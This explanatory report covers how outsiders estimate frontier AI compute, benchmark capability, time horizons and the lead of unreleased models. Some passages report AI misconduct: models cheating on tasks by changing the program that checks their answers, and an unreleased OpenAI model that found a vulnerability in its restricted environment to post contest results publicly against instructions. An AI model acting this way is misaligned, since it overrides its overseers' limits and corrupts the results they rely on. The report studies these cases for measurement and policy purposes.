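# Measuring frontier AI capabilities when models, compute and programmes are only partly observable

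## What can and cannot be observed from outside

Measuring frontier AI from outside means working out how capable the most advanced AI systems are, how much computing power their developers have and how quickly better systems are coming, without access to the developers' internal records. A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models in the United States, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them. All of these companies publish some information, but not enough for outsiders to determine these figures directly. Regulators, export-control officials and investors need the figures, so researchers estimate them from test scores, company accounts, satellite images and other evidence.

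A developer acquires chips and the electricity to run them, and uses part of that capacity for training runs, the long computations that produce a model with certain capabilities. The time between one model and a clearly better one gives the pace of development. Outsiders usually see part of one of these quantities and infer the adjacent ones, for instance by estimating the largest training run that a given stock of chips would allow. An error in the chip estimate therefore carries through to the estimates of capabilities and pace, and from there into forecasts.

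The developer sees every link for its own systems. Everybody else sees less.

| Link | Outside evaluator with access | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Little | Company filings, plus whatever it demands or investigates | Earnings reports, satellite images, analysts' counts |
| Training runs | Little, unless the developer explains | What a disclosure law requires | A technical paper, or nothing |
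| Models | The versions that the developer hands over | The same, plus summaries of internal use where a law requires them | Released models and announcements |
| Capabilities | Its own test results on those versions | Results of voluntary tests | Scores of released models, developers' own reports |
| Pace of development | Changes between tested versions | Much the same as evaluators | Release dates, executives' statements |

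### Units for chips and training runs

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, in a training run. When a developer does not report the total, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, estimates it in one of two ways. It either counts the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, or multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and their *utilisation*, the share of the rated speed that they deliver in practice. Memory bottlenecks and network delays hold utilisation to around 30–50% in large runs. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI used a rated speed of 125 trillion operations per second and assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

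"Utilisation" can also mean the share of a whole fleet of chips that is in use. Chips in a warehouse lower this share, however fast the installed ones run.

Fleets mix chips of very different speeds, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, so 1.5 million of them count as about 1 million H100e. The unit is only a rough guide to useful work because it covers rated speed alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e.

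This first link leaves the most traces, because chip sales show up in company accounts and data centres are visible from above. For Nvidia and AMD, You et al. divide reported revenue by estimated chip prices. For Google's own chips, they use what the supplier, Broadcom, tells its investors. For Amazon, they rely on satellite data and company statements about two large campuses. These sources don't establish who uses the chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the compute developers use separately from the compute they own.

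### From the training run to the model

Outsiders can see less about how particular models were trained. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly known ties to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. New indicators and a changed list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some developers also stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

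A company may use a finished model for real tasks, such as writing its own code, without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders learn of this use when the company decides to tell them, because it produces none of the user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage that a model on sale does.

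Governments can observe only a little more. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear power inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. By contrast, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to provide regular summaries of internal use and confidential summaries of risk, but not the underlying evaluation data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes those tests as voluntary. Private evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation, and Wan and colleagues found that only some developers let third parties test a model before release.

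The public evidence on the pace of development is release dates and remarks by executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code, a figure that Kwon and Casper cite. Nobody outside the company can verify this figure or say how much AI-generated code speeds up the development of its next model.

### Why the missing figures are not a random sample

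If developers drew lots to decide what to publish, the published part would give a fair picture of the whole. Statisticians would call the unpublished data *missing at random*, meaning that whether a value is hidden has nothing to do with what it is. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers it rarely credible to assume that data are missing at random outside an ideal randomised experiment, in which chance alone decides what the researcher sees.

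A model's capability is itself one reason for holding it back. Delaney and Acharya describe months of safety testing before each release, and add that a company whose model speeds up research gains little commercially by selling the same help to its competitors. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model with gold-medal-level results in the leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (November 2026) relayed an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said their companies' next models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than any released model, and thought that some might never reach the public. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they include no scores.

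A developer can still use every model it releases, so the best model inside the companies is at least as good as the best public one. The best public model therefore gives a lower bound on the best model in existence, but no upper bound. Estimating the size of the gap between the two requires other evidence.

What developers choose to publish can make a model look better than it is. They readily publish capability results, but Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests. A model trained on some of the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel the one from the selection of models, which makes the frontier look lower than it is.

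Analysts usually fill a gap in the data by copying a value from a similar case. The US Census Bureau does this when a household leaves an income question blank. Manski (2022) criticises the practice in *Inference with Imputed Data* because nobody knows how close the copied values are to the real ones. Epoch AI does something similar when it estimates an unreported utilisation figure from comparable models of the same period. This is fairly safe for utilisation, since engineering limits keep the figure in a narrow range. Doing the same for a secret training run assumes that developers who keep quiet resemble those who publish, which is uncertain.

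### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Sampling uncertainty* is error from finite or noisy data, assuming the model used to interpret the data is right. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about that model, including its form, its categories and its assumptions about what nobody outside has seen. To see the difference, suppose a chip company reports revenue of $50 billion, and an analyst wants to know how many chips it sold. She obtains 25 invoices with an average price of $25,000 per chip. The sampling error is $2,000 either way, so she estimates that the company sold between 1.85 and 2.17 million chips. With 2,500 invoices, the error shrinks to $200 and the range to 1.98–2.02 million.

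Now suppose a fifth of the revenue came from network switches. The company then sold 1.6 million chips, which is outside both ranges. Another million chip invoices would only make the analyst more confident in a wrong number, because the mistake is in converting revenue to chips. Manski makes a similar distinction between statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, and identification problems, which require better data rather than more data.

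An analyst who suspects such a mistake can include that uncertainty in the calculation by running a *Monte Carlo simulation*. She gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from each range, computes the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. If she lets the share of revenue from chips vary from 75% to 100% and the price from $23,000 to $27,000, 90% of the results fall between about 1.5 and 2.0 million chips.

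That range is a 90% *credible interval*, meaning that it has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions hold. Here it contains the true 1.6 million. Had chips brought in only 60% of the revenue, the answer would have been 1.2 million, well outside the range. More draws would not help with this, because they only bring the result closer to what the analyst's assumptions imply and have no bearing on whether those assumptions are true. Manski makes this point about repeated random imputation, which he shows is a Monte Carlo method.

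Credible intervals in this field can be very wide. Epoch AI grades its training-compute records by their 90% ranges, which run from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 either way for the most speculative. GPT-4 is in the most speculative group, so the top of its range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

The estimates from even a careful simulation can change when its assumptions do. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their model of Google's chips after feedback from experts, now assuming that Google moves to each new chip generation faster and that Broadcom earns a lower margin. The estimated number of chips rose by about 5% and their total cost by about 3%, but the estimated computing power rose by 36%, although the chips Google had actually bought were the same. Anyone who had used the old estimate to judge how large a model Google could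 train would have relied on a figure about a quarter below the revised one. Simulations run on the old assumptions could not have revealed this gap.

### Reporting a range instead of a point

*Partial identification* reports such a quantity as the full range of values that the data and stated assumptions allow, so the analyst does not have to choose among assumptions that the data cannot test. Suppose that four companies disclose 6 million chips between them, and that a fifth, which discloses nothing, holds between 0 and 3 million. The total is then between 6 and 9 million. An audit of the four would confirm the 6 million but would not narrow the range. Assuming that the fifth company holds the average of the other four, 1.5 million, gives a single total of 7.5 million, but the added precision comes entirely from that assumption. Evidence about the fifth company would justify a narrower range.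 If its power supply cannot run more than 2 million chips, and it stores none, the total is between 6 and 8 million.

The same reasoning works for averages and shares. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, begins with an identity:

average of all = (average of the seen × share seen) + (average of the unseen × share unseen)

The data supply everything needed to calculate the overall average except the average of the unobserved cases. Substituting the lowest and highest values this could take gives the range for the overall average. In Manski's example of American family poverty in 2011, 38% of families had missing data. With no assumption about the missing incomes, the poverty rate could be anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%. The Census Bureau filled in the missing incomes with copied values and got 17.6%.

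The hardware audit by Ríos and colleagues allows a similar calculation for AI. They found signs of Nvidia chips in 1,581 of 3,876 widely downloaded open models, and no sign of any chip in at least 40%. If their classification is right, at least 41% of the models used Nvidia chips in training, and the share could be above 80%. If the models with no sign of a chip used Nvidia's at the same rate as the rest, the share would be roughly two-thirds. But the press has widely reported that DeepSeek trained on Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek's model documentation does not mention it, so models trained on other companies' chips may well be more likely to show no sign of their hardware.

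Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to use. William Cochran, a statistician who had helped to propose a related calculation for surveys in 1954, had come to agree by 1977. Manski replies that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A narrow range will not settle an argument if it depends on an assumption that few people accept.

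The width of the range matters more for some decisions than for others. If a rule applied once the five companies held more than 5 million chips, a range of 6 to 9 million would be enough to show that it applied. If the threshold were 7 million, someone would need to learn more about the fifth company to tell whether the rule applied.

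## Measuring models that outsiders can test

Outsiders know more about released models than about any other part of frontier AI, because anyone with an account can test them. The usual tool is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score measures how well a model did on those tasks with a given amount of reasoning time and supporting software. Researchers have to infer how capable the model is in general and what it could do under other conditions.

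Single benchmarks also have a short useful life, because they can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%, even if one is much better than another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score.

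### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index has a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Together they determine the score that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. It rises towards 100% for more capable models and falls towards 0% for weaker ones. The slope determines how quickly it rises. The formula comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who have taken different exams.

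Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying this by each slope gives 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59% and 72%.

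| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Analysts know a model's score and want to estimate its capability, so they use the curve in reverse. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI suggests an ECI of about 150. If bad luck had lowered the score to 67%, the estimate would be 148.8. On WeirdML, a drop of the same size, from 59% to 54%, would lower the estimate from 150 to 147.4. ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so it gives a more precise estimate for models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty.

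A benchmark gives almost no information about models far above its difficulty. A model with an ECI of 170 should score 99.4% on ARC-AGI and one with 174 should score 99.8%, a difference that a single wrong answer can hide. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 88% and 91%.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, from one large table of scores. This works because benchmarks overlap in the models they test. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, B's results allow a comparison between A and C. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

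### The Bayesian fit and the credible interval

Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best matched the scores. To draw error bars, they moved one model's estimated capability until the fit became 5% worse. Readers cannot tell from these error bars how likely the true value is to lie inside them.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A Bayesian fit starts from *priors*, which are assumptions about how plausible each value is before the analyst looks at the data. Epoch AI uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, so all values within wide limits start out equally plausible. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, developer or training compute.

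The fit also allows for noise in the scores. A score typically deviates from its expected value μ by 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is the typical deviation on that benchmark when the expected score is 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the typical deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%.

In a standard run, a computer then draws 4,000 combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in proportion to how well they explain the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

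Each draw contains a value for every model, so an analyst can count how often one model's value is higher than another's. If it is higher in 3,600 of the 4,000 draws, the estimated probability that the model is more capable is 90%. Separate intervals do not provide this probability. Before the change, Epoch AI published intervals of 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3. These overlap, so a reader could only guess how likely o3 was to be more capable.

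The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models in every draw, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 at its high setting had 2.65, and GPT-4 had 1.60. If the 0.84-unit gap between the first two equals 20 points, GPT-4 scores 125.

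These two anchor models have no credible interval because Epoch AI fixed their values by definition, not because anyone knows their capability exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is larger than the one between the two anchors. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Hong (2026) published a test of six models the same day, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, when those two models held the top two places in the index.

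Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 points for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Some of the eight-point difference between 166 and 174 may come from the new fitting method.

### What the interval leaves out

The credible interval accounts for noisy scores, missing scores and uncertain slopes, but not for the structural uncertainty about whether one number is the right way to describe a model.

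Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single number, and they chose the simplest model to see whether it would be informative. It predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Its errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

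Such differences can reverse a ranking. Lee calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company choosing a model to write code by overall score alone would have picked the one that scored lower in software engineering.

An index can also score each model on several abilities. In a four-axis version of the ECI, each benchmark has a weight for each of four abilities, and a model's expected score depends on the weighted sum. A model can therefore make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another. The resulting axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-and-answer tests. On this version, the leading models of August 2026 are above human experts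 in scientific knowledge and below them on abstract puzzles, which a single axis could not show.

The extra detail requires extra assumptions. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and weights explain the data equally well, and repeated runs of the four-axis fit produce the same axes only if the analyst adds information. One addition is the expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, so any progress measured from the result would be partly assumed. Even with these additions, four runs in ten place the human groups differently on the axis for long computer tasks. The ECI is cruder, but it is better evidence on whether models improve over time because it doesn't need an assumption about release dates.

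The choice of benchmarks matters as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores from the launch of Fable 5.2, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
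| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% (as Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | not given |

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks last of the three in coding and first in business workflows, so an index with more workflow benchmarks would give it a higher score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

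Reasonable people can disagree about what a general index should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they consider it bad at software engineering.

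Ho and colleagues point out that developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better at anything else. If they do this for many of the benchmarks in the index, the model's ECI rises, and its interval may even narrow because its scores are consistent.

How Epoch AI handles perfect scores has become more important as models improve. The ECI curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. To avoid this, Epoch AI treats every score above 99.9% as 99.9%. On the ARC-AGI curve, a perfect score taken alone therefore implies an ECI of 178. If the limit were 99%, it would imply 167.

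The index combines many scores, so one perfect result has less influence than this. But the leading models now come close to the maximum on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems included in the ECI. Epoch AI partly guards against this by scoring a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the limit still affects the index.

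### Time horizons

An ECI of 174 does not tell anyone what work a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses a unit with a more obvious meaning. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits the model's success against the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

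Here t is the time people need for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty that Epoch AI has to estimate from the scores.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and each doubling halves its odds. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on a 4-hour task, 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 1-hour task, and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour. Neither horizon is the time the model itself takes, which may be minutes for a 4-hour task.

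The result depends on how METR fits the curve. In its March 2026 post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR reported a correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the models and their answers had not changed.

A more serious limit is the shortage of long tasks. METR gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Solving one more of those five would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and rerunning them would not show how it does on other tasks of that length. METR was also among the outside evaluators that tested Fable 5.2 before release, but the Hindustan Times report on the launch gives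 no time horizon for the model.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for instance by changing the program that checks its answer instead of solving the task. They can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and the measured time horizon generally rises in that order. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

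The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the wide interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of about 6.5. More testing would not show which value to use, because each measures something different. Someone who wants to hand over work and get a usable result should count cheating as failure. But attempts that involve cheating don't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so someone who wants to know that may prefer to leave them out.

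But leaving them out assumes that the results are missing at random, which is doubtful here because a model may cheat more often on tasks it cannot solve. If so, the remaining attempts make the model look more capable than it is.

Time horizons and the ECI largely agree where both have good data. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

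That rule would give Fable 5.2 a horizon of more than 80 hours, but there are too few tasks of that length to check the estimate. The conversion is therefore least reliable for the models that people most want to know about. The agreement also doesn't settle how fast capability is growing, because the same progress appears as a steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon.

### How the set-up changes the score

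A model needs a *harness*, or scaffold, to work on a computer or play a game. This software shows the model the current state of the task, records earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. Evaluators choose the harness, and their choice can affect the results as much as the model does.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of interactive puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not depend on any developer's features, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method for managing the record of earlier steps. OpenAI gave the higher figure in its announcement.

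Both results are real, and which to use depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it treats their models alike. The other harness better shows what Astra can do for a customer who uses OpenAI's tools. Repeated tests with the Standard harness alone would not have revealed that the same model could score 99.9%.

This makes even a public model only partly observable. Testers see only what it does with the harnesses they have tried, so their best result is a lower bound on what it can do. A better harness may later improve that result without any change to the model.

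The ECI does not include ARC-AGI-3, but differences in set-up affect the index too. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself in a consistent way and takes other scores from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Thinking time also matters. In older Epoch AI data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a set of competition mathematics problems in its ordinary mode and 78% with extended thinking. Its ECI was 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it.

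The result of a close comparison can depend on which tasks are counted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

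The report does not give Fable's score, but suppose it averaged 50% on the 113 tasks. Its average on all 122 could then be anywhere from 46% to 54%, depending on how it would have done on the other nine. Astra would still be ahead, by between about 2 and 9 points.

The rule for combining repeated attempts can change a score just as much. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be at least 62.5%, and could be as high as 92.5% if it got each remaining question right four times out of five. A person who checks each answer may care most about the average, but a company that wants to run the model without checks should care more about the all-five figure.

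### Tests on real work

Most benchmarks have well-defined tasks and quick scoring, whereas real work often comes with unclear instructions and a client who has to accept the result. Some researchers therefore test models on actual work. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee.

This result is consistent with the ECI, which compares models only with one another, so the best of them can still fall short of what a particular employer needs. The result shows that a record score is no evidence that a model can replace a member of staff. It comes from one institute, whose research work and standards are not typical of the economy, so it is weak evidence of how models would do in a call centre or an accounts department.

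A strict standard can produce a low pass rate even when most of the work is good. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, requires work to meet every point of a detailed brief. According to IBTimes UK, one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score on the benchmark's main measure to zero. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each step of a ten-step job right, it completes all ten without an error only about 60% of the time.

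The *Remote Labor Index* covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

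The best agent had completed only 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the benchmark came out. Part of the increase since then may come from the stronger scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models. Running the older models with the same scaffolding would show how much of the increase came from the models.

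## Estimating models that have not been released

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps to itself. They can still estimate its lead over the best public model from how fast models improve and how long developers hold them back:

hidden lead = rate of progress × delay before release

If the best models gain 15 ECI points a year and developers release each model six weeks after they begin using it, their internal models lead their released ones by about 1.7 points on average. If they wait six months, the average lead is 7.5 points, close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8.

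The formula gives an average because models arrive in steps. Suppose a developer finishes a model every twelve weeks, each about 3.5 points better than the last, and releases it six weeks later. The company then has a model about 3.5 points ahead of its public one for six weeks, and no lead for the next six. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines through such steps. This gives a better average, but an outsider still can't tell which half of the cycle the company is in today.

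### Rate, delay and eventual release

The rate is somewhat uncertain. The public record rose by 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026, or about 19 points a year, though part of the rise may come from Epoch AI's new fitting method. A comparison with open-weight models, which anyone can download, implies a still faster pace. According to Epoch AI, these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, which is equivalent to 24 points a year.

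| Delay before release | Lead at 15 points a year | At 19 points a year | At 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

These rates come from public models, so they describe progress inside the companies weeks or months ago. If progress has sped up since, the real lead is larger than the table shows.

A fixed delay in access hides more whenever progress accelerates. The essay *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures project. In that scenario, the best internal model of June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, so the insiders' speed-up has grown from 1.4 times the outsiders' to about 9 times, although the lag is still three months.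 The scenario may well be wrong, but the general point does not depend on it.

Estimates of the delay before public release are mostly guesswork. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says only that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

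An average of past delays is also likely to be too low, because it leaves out models that are still waiting. If a company released four models after six weeks each and has held a fifth for eight months, its recorded average is still six weeks. The fifth model enters the average only once it is released, when it no longer adds to the hidden lead.

The formula does not cover models that are never released. For these, the relevant measure is how long it takes any developer to release an equally capable model, because the original developer's lead over publicly available models ends at that point.

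### What outsiders learned about particular models, and from whom

Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in the spring of 2026. The public waited longer, because Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected organisations. *Model access for third-parties* reports that in late June the most powerful internal models were still not for sale to the public.

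Release is not always permanent either. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases, notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos, which was restricted, and Fable, which had been widely available. Anyone measuring the delay therefore has to choose between the dates of the announcement, the first restricted access and lasting public access, and this choice can change the measured delay by months.

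OpenAI revealed one of its internal models in two stages. Around May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods, had got around restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had responded by pausing access, adding monitoring and then letting a limited group use the model again. OpenAI chose when to disclose both the mathematical result and the failures.

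One piece of the model's work reached the public by accident. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its restricted environment, then submitted its method to the contest's public page. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it, and later record entries cite it. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine an unreleased model's work without waiting for an announcement, although the work covered only one narrow skill.

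In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. This many results provide better evidence of broad mathematical ability than a single proof, but readers cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted. Outsiders learned from a Wall Street Journal report in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so withholding one model did not hold back the public frontier for long.

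METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) revealed three more models on 5 November. METR, whose time horizons the previous section described, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The company had finished training the models in July, in August–September and in September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic gave METR access and kept the right to redact non-public information from the published version.

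### Why these cases are a poor sample

Developers decided what to reveal in nearly all of these cases, and they have good reason to announce successes. Suppose a company lets a model try 200 open problems, and the model has a 1% chance of solving each. It has an 87% chance of solving at least one. If it does, the company announces the solution, and the public hears that the model can solve open problems, although it fails on about 99 out of 100.

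Outsiders sometimes infer a trend from such announcements. In the discussion of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a commenter argues that OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematics olympiad fits a time horizon that doubles every three and a half months. The commenter answers the objection that OpenAI may have been lucky by pointing out that Google won gold too. A second gold makes luck less likely, but a company whose model had failed would have had little reason to announce it. A good olympiad score is also weak evidence of how long a model can work on other tasks.

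Silence is even harder to interpret. A company that has announced nothing may have no model better than its public one, or it may have a much better one that it is keeping secret from competitors. Silence would be informative only if developers consistently announced every advance within a known time, which they did not do in the cases above.

Withholding models on safety grounds causes a worse problem, because the most capable models are the least likely to be released. Suppose developers agreed not to release any model that could break into well-defended computer systems unaided. Public scores would level off near that threshold while internal models kept improving. An outsider using the formula would see slower progress and conclude that the hidden lead had shrunk when it was growing.

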